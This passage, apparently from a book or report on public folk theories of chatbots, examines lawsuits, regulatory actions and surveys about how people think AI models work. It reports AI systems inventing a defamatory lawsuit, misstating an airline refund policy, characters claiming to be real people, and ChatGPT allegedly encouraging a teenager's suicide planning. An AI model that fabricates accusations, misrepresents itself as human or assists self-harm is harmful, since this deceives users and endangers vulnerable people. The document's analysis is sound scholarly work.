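Critics used the description to argue that the product was unreliable. In the Morning Consult report, the Democratic congressman Jake Auchincloss called AI "a word prediction algorithm." Auchincloss, who had called for AI regulation, thought that neither the public nor his colleagues in Congress understood the technology. Shah called language models "stochastic machines" that would always cause problems unless people expected less of them. Both described the mechanism in nearly the same way, but Auchincloss wanted society to control the technology, while Shah stressed users' expectations. These aims are compatible, but neither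 follows from the fact that a program predicts words.

The companies could also use the description of chatbots as text predictors in their defence. If a program merely produces likely words, nobody at the company chose them or knew they were false. OpenAI made a similar argument in the first American defamation case about ChatGPT to be decided on the evidence.

### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, wanted a summary of a new lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. He first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and gave it only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read documents. When he entered the link again, it produced a summary of an imaginary lawsuit about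 embezzlement from the foundation. At the next attempt, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and friend of Riehl's.

The model processed the link only as text. The link contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", which were presumably enough for a program that continues text to produce a complaint involving the foundation.

Riehl had more reason than most users to doubt ChatGPT, because he sat on the foundation's board, had the real complaint in front of him and had received "flat-out fictional" answers from ChatGPT before. Even so, he testified that at one point he suspected it had found some other lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. Schwartz had similarly thought that "Varghese" might be unpublished. When a search failed to confirm what ChatGPT had written, both men thought it might have found something the search had missed. Riehl established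 within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued in Georgia that June. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case, as Brown and Hummel (2024) reported in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, so both sides gathered evidence. OpenAI then used the predictor theory as a defence in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). Its expert explained that the model generates text "by predicting what words will come next", and that preventing every error was nearly impossible. He added that checking each answer for accuracy as the model wrote it was not technically feasible, and that any attempt would reduce the speed that made the product useful. OpenAI also said that no employee knew about the output before Riehl saw it. A public figure in an American defamation case must prove "actual malice", meaning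 that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Walters drew the opposite conclusion from the same unreliability. He argued that if OpenAI knew its program would invent things, it was negligent to release it. Cason rejected this in May 2025. She reasoned that Walters's rule would make a developer liable for every mistaken output, however careful it had been, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog that quotes her order at length. That would be strict liability, and Georgia law required fault. Walters had also offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. The disagreement was about who should be liable for errors that everyone expected, not about how ChatGPT works.

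Cason gave two other reasons for ruling against Walters. Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm, and the output was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it for "actual facts" without checking. She relied on OpenAI's warnings, including a line under the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". AEI, a think tank, notes that she also relied on ChatGPT's replies that it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation sued.

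Under this part of the ruling, a false accusation by ChatGPT does not legally damage anyone's reputation if a reasonable person knows that ChatGPT invents things. But Cason's reasonable reader had Riehl's knowledge and experience. Schwartz had presumably seen similar warnings when he signed up, and he still cited six invented cases in a court filing. It is hard to know what Cason would have decided if the output had reached a reader like him, who believed it and passed it on.

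According to Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind have no future if such disclaimers are always enough. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that they will always be enough. As chatbots become more accurate, people have better reason to believe them. A court may then find it harder to assume that a reasonable user doesn't, so improving a chatbot could weaken one of its developer's defences.

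A second case has begun to test this. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge, Adams, ruled in July 2026 that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck could continue his suit over false accusations of rape, assault and other crimes in a chatbot's output. He alleges that one person who had read such output told him they believed he had taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot. Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that a chatbot's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question.

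Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot itself. He alleges that it admitted giving false statements about him to exactly 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. A language model has no record of its other conversations unless the company's software supplies one, and it cannot learn its makers' motives by inspecting its weights, so these admissions may well be as invented as the accusations. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a program that he described as a habitual source of falsehoods. But Claims Journal (2026) reported that Adams would not "discount the possibility" at this early stage that the AI "can review and understand its own programming". She had seen no technical evidence and had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour. A mistaken belief about how chatbots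 work therefore helped the lawsuit go ahead, though other allegations did too.

### Air Canada's chatbot

OpenAI argued that none of its employees had known about the words. Air Canada's defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) came closer to blaming the chatbot itself. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

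Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this submission "remarkable" and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The case is poor evidence that anybody at Air Canada believed the chatbot had a will of its own, because the phrase "a separate legal entity" was Rivers's and lawyers often try any argument that might clear their client.

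Rivers held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. He noted that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so he decided the case without knowing whether an employee had written the answer in advance or a language model had composed it. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website was more accurate than another. Moffatt bought the tickets, whereas Riehl had warnings and the real document and didn't act on the false answer.

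### Italy's temporary block

Italy acted against ChatGPT before either judgment. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access there. The Garante gave several grounds:

- OpenAI had suffered a data breach on 20 March that exposed users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details.
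- It had not told people that it was collecting their data, and seemed to have no legal basis for using so much of it to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false, although European law requires personal data to be accurate.
- OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, but it did nothing to check users' ages.

Most of these complaints would make sense under any of the four folk theories, since they concern what OpenAI did with data and whom it allowed to use ChatGPT. The objection to training does depend on how language models work, specifically on where their training text came from. People can easily overlook this when they argue about whether a chatbot searches, predicts or thinks.

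The accuracy complaint comes closest to the search theory. If ChatGPT kept a file on each person, OpenAI could correct a false entry. The Garante evidently knew that correction might not be so simple, because in April it required OpenAI to give people a way to have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. It also required a publicity campaign on the use of personal data in training. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI had published more information about its data practices, added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

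### A search engine in EU law

By 2026 ChatGPT could search the web. The European Commission's press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, announced that ChatGPT was now a "Very Large Online Search Engine". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that it was the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Digital Services Act. Being classed as a search engine brings extra duties in the EU, while in the United States the comparison might protect OpenAI from lawsuits.

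Under the Digital Services Act, a service counts as a search engine if people can, in principle, use it to search the whole web. The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to minors, elections, public security, fundamental rights and users' physical and mental well-being. It must also pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and publish a record of the advertisements it shows.

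The Commission chose this designation because the Act had no category for chatbots and this was the nearest one that fitted. The classification depends on a function that ChatGPT now has, and Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued for it in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web. The designation therefore doesn't show that regulators believed the search theory.

ChatGPT fits the search engine category imperfectly, because it still gives many answers without searching. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unsettled whether the duties cover ordinary conversation. They see a case for covering it, because the Act also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems". On that reading, OpenAI would have to consider what ChatGPT tells a teenager about her medicine even when it answers without searching.

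## What interviews and surveys found, 2023 to 2026

Steven Schwartz and Frederick Riehl had to testify about what they thought ChatGPT was doing, so their theories are on record. From 2023 on, researchers asked similar questions of people who weren't involved in lawsuits, using interviews and focus groups to learn which theories they hold and how they arrive at them. Pollsters then tried to measure how many people hold these theories, but their results depend a good deal on which answers they offered.

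### Where the theories come from

For *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with laypeople about chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants had theories about where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it uses that knowledge, what the chatbot is like, and what users can expect from it. Only the theories about knowledge concern how a chatbot works. Someone can, for example, be sure that a chatbot is polite and bad at arithmetic without knowing how it produces a sentence.

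Participants built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using chatbots, and comparing them with familiar objects. The term "machine learning" alone could easily lead a user to conclude, wrongly, that the chatbot learns during every conversation, because it sounds like a continuous process. The theories also shaped how participants used chatbots, much as Kempton's informants set their thermostats according to what they believed about the furnace.

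CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the United States and India, found that interviewees had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and produce language, so they used human terms such as "thinking". Someone who says a chatbot "thinks" may therefore hold the agent theory or may just lack a better word.

*How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?* (Di Lodovico, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. They reasoned both inductively, from the pictures to a general theory, and deductively, from a theory they already had to an explanation of a particular picture. They formed a wide range of theories and attributed various "mental states" to the program. Deductive reasoning may help a wrong theory survive, as it did when Schwartz could not find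 "Varghese".

A person may also treat a chatbot in more than one way. Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues ran nine focus groups with 24 middle school students, who tried ChatGPT freely at a science museum. The students sometimes tested what it knew and could do, sometimes treated it as a peer, and sometimes explored a subject that interested them. The researchers applied these labels to parts of a conversation rather than to individual students.

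### Strange answers

One interview study suggests that a program's failures can strengthen a user's exaggerated picture of it, although Weizenbaum expected failures to eventually make users give up that picture. For *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave them meaningless replies, not merely false ones. Novices saw these replies as the machine's own acts, while people who had a computing background or regularly used language models saw them as errors.

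The nonsense also changed how participants saw ChatGPT, which until then had seemed soothing and polite. They came to see it as either an unfamiliar "alien" or a humanlike being that might be hostile to humankind, and some of their feelings were unsettling.

This is the clearest description in the interview literature of people moving towards the agent theory, and the fear it describes could plausibly turn into a demand for strict limits. But Rapp and colleagues suggest that the replies may have revealed a fear of AI that people already had, in which case the novices' theory would be a symptom of that fear. Regular use protected people just as well as technical training did. Perhaps they were protected by having seen chatbots fail before, rather than by knowing why they fail.

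### What programmers expect

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, started with a workshop in Copenhagen, where about 45 software engineering researchers pooled the confusions they had come across. The team then read 500 conversations about programming in Python from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations that people had with a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024.

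The WildChat chatbot could not access the web, run code, accept files or remember earlier conversations, so a request that relied on any of these abilities might reveal a false belief. O'Brien and colleagues found requests that seemed to rely on web access, code execution, output other than text, and access to the user's own computer. Riehl made this kind of request by sending a link to the lawsuit.

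However, users may paste in a link just to see what happens, so a request doesn't prove that they think the chatbot can fulfill it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe potential misconceptions, which they infer rather than measure. The conversations are also anonymous, so some of the "programmers" may have been complete beginners.

Their other evidence is less systematic. One researcher described a user who was told by a chatbot that a task would take several weeks, and who came back weeks later to ask how it was going. Another had a colleague who believed that uploading a data file would stop a chatbot from inventing anything about that data. In earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues review, programmers described ChatGPT as running Google searches when the logs showed that web search was off, and students most often pictured such assistants as retrieving information, often by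 keyword. People who used a chatbot with tools commonly expected it to follow fixed rules, such as a decision tree. So both the search theory and the script theory appear among people who study or use computing.

Some of these beliefs later came true. In 2023 OpenAI let GPT-4 run Python code, at first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. The belief "It tests my code before showing it to me" was then false for some customers but might be true for others. Such beliefs are about the product a company builds around a model, so a user who correctly understood next-word prediction still wouldn't know from that whether the product could run code.

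### Which companies people see behind a chatbot

Users also have to work out for themselves who receives their data, which none of the four theories covers. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 adults to book a New York hotel twice, once using ChatGPT with an extension from the travel company Expedia and once using Google's Gemini with Google's own hotel service. The researchers supplied the prompts and some fake personal details, stopped each participant just before the booking went through and showed a picture of a successful confirmation. Each participant then drew a diagram of where the data had gone while explaining it aloud.

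Wang and colleagues sorted the drawings and explanations into four mental models, which differ in the chatbot's role among the companies and services involved. In one, "Representation", the chatbot represents its parent company. Participants had a simpler and more uniform picture of the booking with ChatGPT than of the one with Gemini. They also trusted the ChatGPT booking more and had fewer concerns about it, although the data went to two companies instead of one and people usually trust a company's own services more than those of an outside partner.

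The paper attributes the extra trust to the simpler picture. But the study had only 21 participants and two products, so the difference may instead reflect how people felt about Google and OpenAI. Still, the study shows that people can be reassured by a simple picture of a more complicated arrangement.

For questions of liability, a belief about whom a chatbot represents may be more useful than a belief about how it generates text. A customer who sees a chatbot as representing its company holds a view close to the tribunal's in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

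### Metaphors for AI

Interviews can't show how common a theory is or whether it is spreading. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues surveyed 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They recruited about 1,000 people a month for twelve months, and technical problems kept them from collecting data in the other four. They asked "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had people complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They disabled copying and pasting, threw out 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, and ended up with 11,790 usable metaphors.

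Software grouped similar metaphors into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 dominant metaphors. These included a tool, a brain, a god, a thief and a "synthesizer", which covered answers about stringing ideas together and a chef combining ingredients. Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score how humanlike, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. For instance, "AI is a friend" makes AI sound more humanlike than "AI is a library" does.

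Over the period, the average score for human-likeness rose by 34% and the score for warmth by 41%. Both rises were statistically significant, and human-likeness rose more steadily (its correlation with time was 0.80, compared with 0.62 for warmth). The scores are on a scale derived from a language model's output, so the 34% rise does not mean that 34% more people came to believe AI has a mind. A person who calls AI a friendly assistant may also only be describing its tone, which companies had made friendlier.

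The metaphors and scores together accounted for 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18% in how willing they were to use it, which is a strong result for a single typed sentence. "God", "brain" and "thief" were the most informative metaphors, and people who answered "thief" trusted AI less. But some of the result is close to circular, since calling AI a thief already expresses distrust. The question was about how AI works, but "thief" describes where the training material came from, and "god" describes power. The researchers had told participants that accuracy didn't matter, which probably encouraged such answers.

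Cheng and colleagues write that perceptions of AI fundamentally shape decisions to regulate it, but cite other research for this. Their own survey measured trust and use, but a person who trusts AI and uses it every day may still want it regulated, as most people do with cars.

The results also suggest that the agent theory doesn't always lead to fear. People in this survey who saw AI as more humanlike tended to trust it more, whereas a humanlike ChatGPT could seem like an enemy to people interviewed by Rapp and colleagues. Whether a humanlike machine alarms people probably depends on what sort of human they imagine. In the survey, women, older people and people of colour tended to describe AI in more humanlike terms. Older people and people of colour also trusted it more, but women may trust it less than men.

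*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reported that 49% of language model users in a January 2025 Elon University survey thought the models were smarter than they were themselves. People can believe this without supposing that the models want anything, just as they can with a chess program.

### The Searchlight survey

The most direct attempt to count folk theories was an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by Tavern Research and the Searchlight Institute, a think tank. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one (the survey's margin of error was 3.2 percentage points). The figures below on how people think chatbots work come from Mishra's analysis of the institute's published dataset.

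Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Fewer (39%) knew that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. Another 33% thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

Searchlight then asked what actually happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT. The answers were:

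- it looks up the exact answer in a database (45%)
- it guesses what words should come next, based on patterns it learned (28%)
- it follows a script of prewritten responses (21%)
- a human in the background writes each answer (6%)

The first three correspond to the search, predictor and script theories. Mishra counts only the second answer as correct, so 72% were wrong.

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database. On the question of how AI learns, however, frequent users and college graduates both did better than other people. One possible reason is that news stories often mention the text that companies train their models on, while the box that users see every day looks like a search engine's.

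The 6% who chose the hidden-human answer resemble the ELIZA users who were hard to convince that the program was not human, and they would benefit most from a disclosure notice. But few of them may actually believe that a human is involved, because a few per cent of respondents will apparently choose almost any answer. When asked what chatbots do, 5% said that they mainly play video games and 4% that they manage spreadsheets.

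Mishra worries that people who think chatbots take their answers from a database of checked facts will trust them too much. This is plausible, but the survey figures he cites do not test it. *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?* (2024), an interview and focus group study with 14 participants, found that not all users trusted ChatGPT. The Searchlight Institute called its own question interesting but said it had not led to a larger conclusion.

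### Misunderstanding and the wish for regulation

In the same survey, 67% of respondents were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a similar figure of 65%.

In the Searchlight results, 67% of American adults feared too little regulation and 72% misdescribed how chatbots answer. At least 39% must therefore have done both (67 + 72 − 100 = 39). If both figures were too high by the full margin of error, the minimum would still be about 33%.

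The calculation is valid only if the whole sample answered both questions. It seems likely that Searchlight put the chatbot question to everyone, not only to people who use chatbots, since Mishra gives separate figures for the public and for regular users.

The totals are equally compatible with the claim that ignorance drives demand for AI rules and with its opposite, so the 39% is not evidence for either. This can be seen by working out how strongly each group would have favoured regulation in three cases.

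| | Both wrong about the mechanism and worried about too little regulation | Worried, among the 72% who were wrong | Worried, among the 28% who chose word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 39% | 54% | 100% |
| No relation between the answers | 48% | 67% | 67% |
| Largest possible overlap | 67% | 93% | 0% |

In the top row, everyone who understands word prediction fears too little regulation, and people who misunderstand it are less likely to share that fear. In the bottom row, nobody who understands word prediction has that fear. The actual overlap is somewhere between these extremes, but the two percentages alone are not enough to determine where. Anyone can count it from the public dataset, though the count is not in Mishra's analysis.

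Even knowing how many respondents both held the belief and favoured regulation would not show whether one caused the other. Older respondents, for example, were more likely to think that programmers had written rules for the AI. If older people also favoured regulation for some unrelated reason, age alone could explain why the two views occurred together.

The two questions may have been about different things, because one was about AI and the other about a tool like ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports how the 5,119 adults in its February 2026 survey answered an open question about which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*, at 8%, images and videos at 7%, and generative AI and language models at 6%. Search engines were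 at 3%.

So most people do not think of chatbots first when a pollster says "AI". Someone who told Searchlight that they feared too little regulation might have been thinking of faked videos or killer robots, in which case their theory of how ChatGPT answers would have little to do with that fear. The low figure for search engines is consistent with Searchlight's 45%, because a person can believe that ChatGPT looks things up without thinking of Google when they hear "AI".

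### Problems with the questions

Searchlight's survey had no answer option for the agent theory, which holds that ChatGPT understands the question and decides what to say. Respondents who believed this had to choose between a database, a guess, a script and a hidden person. The survey therefore cannot show how common the agent theory is, although that theory gives the most obvious reason to restrict the machine.

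The four shares add up to 100%, so the survey either didn't offer "don't know" or left those answers out. People choosing at random among four options would be right 25% of the time, and the 28% who chose correctly is within the margin of error of that figure. The overall answers were far from random, since many more people chose the database than the hidden human. But the 28% may include many people who had no theory and picked the option that sounded most technical. Others may have rejected the correct option because of the word "guessing", which sounds like a criticism of a program that is usually right.

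The answer key also doesn't account for web search, which ChatGPT and several of its competitors could do by August 2025. No option described this, so a respondent who had watched ChatGPT list the websites it was consulting might reasonably have chosen the database option as the closest match. "The exact answer" is still wrong, but some of the 45% may have been describing a real part of the product. The survey results don't distinguish them from people who think every reply already exists somewhere.

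A survey question that allows only one answer suits people with one theory, but many people have several. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, note that earlier research found social media users who held conflicting theories at the same time. Searchlight's figures also suggest that people combine theories. While 33% thought that programmers' rules had taught AI to write, only 21% thought that a chatbot follows a script, so at least 12% believed in written rules but chose a different explanation of how a chatbot produces answers. Similarly, at least 11% knew that AI learns from huge amounts of text but did not choose word prediction. Such answers can fit a coherent but mistaken theory, for example that the AI stored the books it read and now looks things up in them.

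Asking people whether they agree with each of several statements avoids part of this problem. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 that used this method. Of the respondents, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33% disagreed, and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed, a group that a forced choice would hide. Only 22% agreed that the systems can make the right decisions without human supervision, though most people thought that the systems should be "held responsible" for the consequences of their decisions.

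These items can also fail to distinguish one folk theory from another. Someone who thinks a chatbot follows a script and someone who imagines an obedient servant with a mind could both agree that AI only does what humans tell it to do. The survey's questions about generative AI also came after an explanation that it creates new content by learning patterns from existing data, so the answers don't fully show how respondents already thought it worked.

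The two surveys differ on whether people know that chatbots invent things. When Searchlight asked what it means for AI to "hallucinate", 51% chose the right definition, 21% thought that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions overwhelm it. Mishra concluded that the other half of the public does not know that AI can make things up. But the question tested knowledge of a term, and many people evidently know about the fault without knowing its name. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, only 40% said that they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, yet 66% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and about 68% rejected the idea that AI never makes things up if it is connected to the internet.

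It isn't obvious what should count as understanding a chatbot. Popowski and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether a person's mental model of a system helps them predict what the system will do, and that the mental model doesn't have to describe the system's insides. They ran such a test with 1,250 people and 25 programs that rank posts in a social media feed. Each participant saw posts in the order one program had ranked them, with no explanation, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

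Participants predicted well, even for some programs that ran on language models, when the program followed a single idea they already knew and applied it roughly as they would have. When any of these conditions failed, their predictions were close to chance, even for programs that only counted words. A program's complexity is therefore a poor guide to how well people can predict what it will do.

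Researchers could test people's understanding of chatbots in a similar way, by asking whether the same question will get the same answer twice and whether a chatbot asked for sources could invent one. Schwartz would have got the second question wrong in March 2023. Somebody who ticks "database" in a survey might answer both correctly when somebody who has learned to say "it predicts the next word" gets both wrong.

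How well a folk theory predicts a chatbot's behavior is a good standard for users, but voters and jurors also need to understand whether a company can change what its chatbot says and whether it would have known about a danger in advance. None of these surveys asked what people think about either question, though a pollster could do so without technical terms.

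## Companion chatbots in court, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 a mother sued a company in federal court in Florida over what its chatbot had written to her son. Many other families have since sued chatbot makers, and nine American states have sued OpenAI. Their cases depend on what a company knew and what it could have changed, and surveys about how chatbots work have not covered either question. The early suits concerned companion chatbots, which people build or use to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. Most later ones concerned ChatGPT, which some people had come to use in the same way.

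### What the families have to prove

Product liability law requires a maker to pay for harm caused by a defective product. Liability is often strict, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove the maker was careless. A product may be defective because of its design or because it lacks a warning. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A claim about a missing warning fails if the warning would have changed nothing, for instance because the user already knew the risk.

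A negligence claim requires that the company owed a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its failure helped to cause the harm. In California, the failure must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, as Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

If the parents of the 15-year-old who stopped taking her medicine sued, they could argue that the company knew her age but built the product so that the model never received it (a design defect), that nobody warned the family about medical advice from the chatbot (failure to warn), or that the company had seen such answers in its own tests and released the chatbot anyway (negligence). None of these claims requires the chatbot to have wanted anything. They fit the predictor theory best because they treat the chatbot as an unreliable product that somebody chose to sell.

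However, courts generally don't treat ideas, words or information as products. One court, for example, refused to apply strict liability to the contents of Dungeons & Dragons books. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives companies another possible defence. A chatbot produces mostly words, so its maker can try both defences.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers "characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and according to his mother's complaint he fell in love with one of them. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google;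 and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on LaMDA, the chatbot that Blake Lemoine later called sentient, and left Google after it refused to release the program. Garcia's complaint quoted the "stochastic parrots" paper, which critics had mostly used to argue that language models understand nothing. Her lawyers used it to show that Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, and to argue that the defendants could therefore foresee that users would imagine that a chatbot had a mind.

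The complaint also described how the app encouraged this. Characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm", an ellipsis appeared as if they were typing, and when users asked, many insisted they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that most of the claims could go ahead. At that stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so she decided only whether they would support the claims if proved.

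### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

In its motion, quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films, television and video games, and argued that Garcia was complaining of harm "by speech". Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive that speech, citing a case in which a beer vendor had challenged a law on behalf of the young men the law barred it from selling to.

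But she found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". It had listed things that chatbots resemble, such as computer-controlled characters in video games, but she wanted to know how chatbots resemble them. Video games have First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot.

Conway relied mainly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett reasoned that if a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out a choice that people made. If the owners instead tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", she thought it less clear that any person has chosen which views to exclude. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case,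 and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

This legal question depends on how chatbots work much more than the questions in *Mata* or *Moffatt* did. If the script theory were true, the answer would be easy, because a person would have written the words. The free-speech group FIRE argued for something close to this in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which describes the training of language models as a series of "indisputably expressive decisions by their developers", whose choices the model then transmits. Tech Justice Law, a group that brings cases against chatbot companies, used the predictor theory to argue the opposite. It described the output as "nothing more than words strung together by probabilistic determinations", without the human intention that speech requires.

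Each side described a real part of the process. Developers decide which kinds of answers to reward, but nobody at the company chooses the particular sentence a user reads. An expert could explain this to a judge, but the explanation wouldn't settle whether shaping how a chatbot tends to respond counts as expressing an idea.

Tech Justice Law also overstated its win, since Conway had postponed deciding whether the output was protected. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, imagined the defence lawyers reading Conway's phrase "at this stage" as an invitation to try to change her mind later. AEI warned that a final ruling against protection would discourage companies from developing generative AI if other courts followed it. The defendants asked to appeal immediately, but Conway refused in July 2025, as Rinkerman (2026) notes in *Allegedly Injurious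 Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*.

### Whether the app is a product

The defendants argued that product liability did not apply to Character.AI because it was a service. Conway answered separately for Garcia's complaints about content and her complaints about design. The content complaints concerned sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The design complaints were that the app didn't check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters with human mannerisms.

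Conway drew on a Florida case in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft had hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app distracted him. That court had treated the app as a product because the alleged defect was in the app and not in any idea it conveyed. She similarly held that Character.AI was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

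Conway's distinction between features and expression works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing the language model. It works less well for human mannerisms. The typing ellipsis presumably comes from ordinary software around the model, but a stutter exists only as words in a reply. The model also has no separate component for affection that a court could call the design. To apply the distinction at trial, a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's declaration of love was a feature or an expression.

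Conway also had to decide whether the company owed Sewell any duty. Under Florida law, a defendant is not ordinarily liable for another person's suicide, although a hospital can be liable for the suicide of a patient in its custody. She did not accept Garcia's argument that control over the app was comparable to custody. But she held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which was enough for the negligence claim.

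### What Sewell believed

One of Garcia's claims depended on what Sewell believed about the chatbot. Under Florida's consumer protection law, she had to show that the company had acted deceptively and that the deception had harmed him. Garcia alleged that Sewell lacked the maturity to understand that the character "was not real", and Conway accepted this as sufficient. But she noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that Sewell thought the app's therapist character had a licence.

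"Not real" could refer to either of the mistakes Weizenbaum had seen in ELIZA's users. Sewell may have thought a human was writing to him, or he may have known it was a program and believed that the program loved him. A trial would have had to examine what he believed, with little evidence except his messages and his journal.

The case never went to trial. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and the plaintiffs permanently dropped the case on 15 October. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records published by an app maker, reports that three other family suits against Character Technologies ended the same way that month. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the public docket. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy a few days before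 she dropped her case. No court ever decided, after hearing evidence from both sides, whether Character.AI's output was speech.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT for his homework. He died by suicide in April 2025, and that August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit alleged that ChatGPT had "validated, encouraged and assisted" him in planning his death, according to their lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the parents called the chatbot a "suicide coach".

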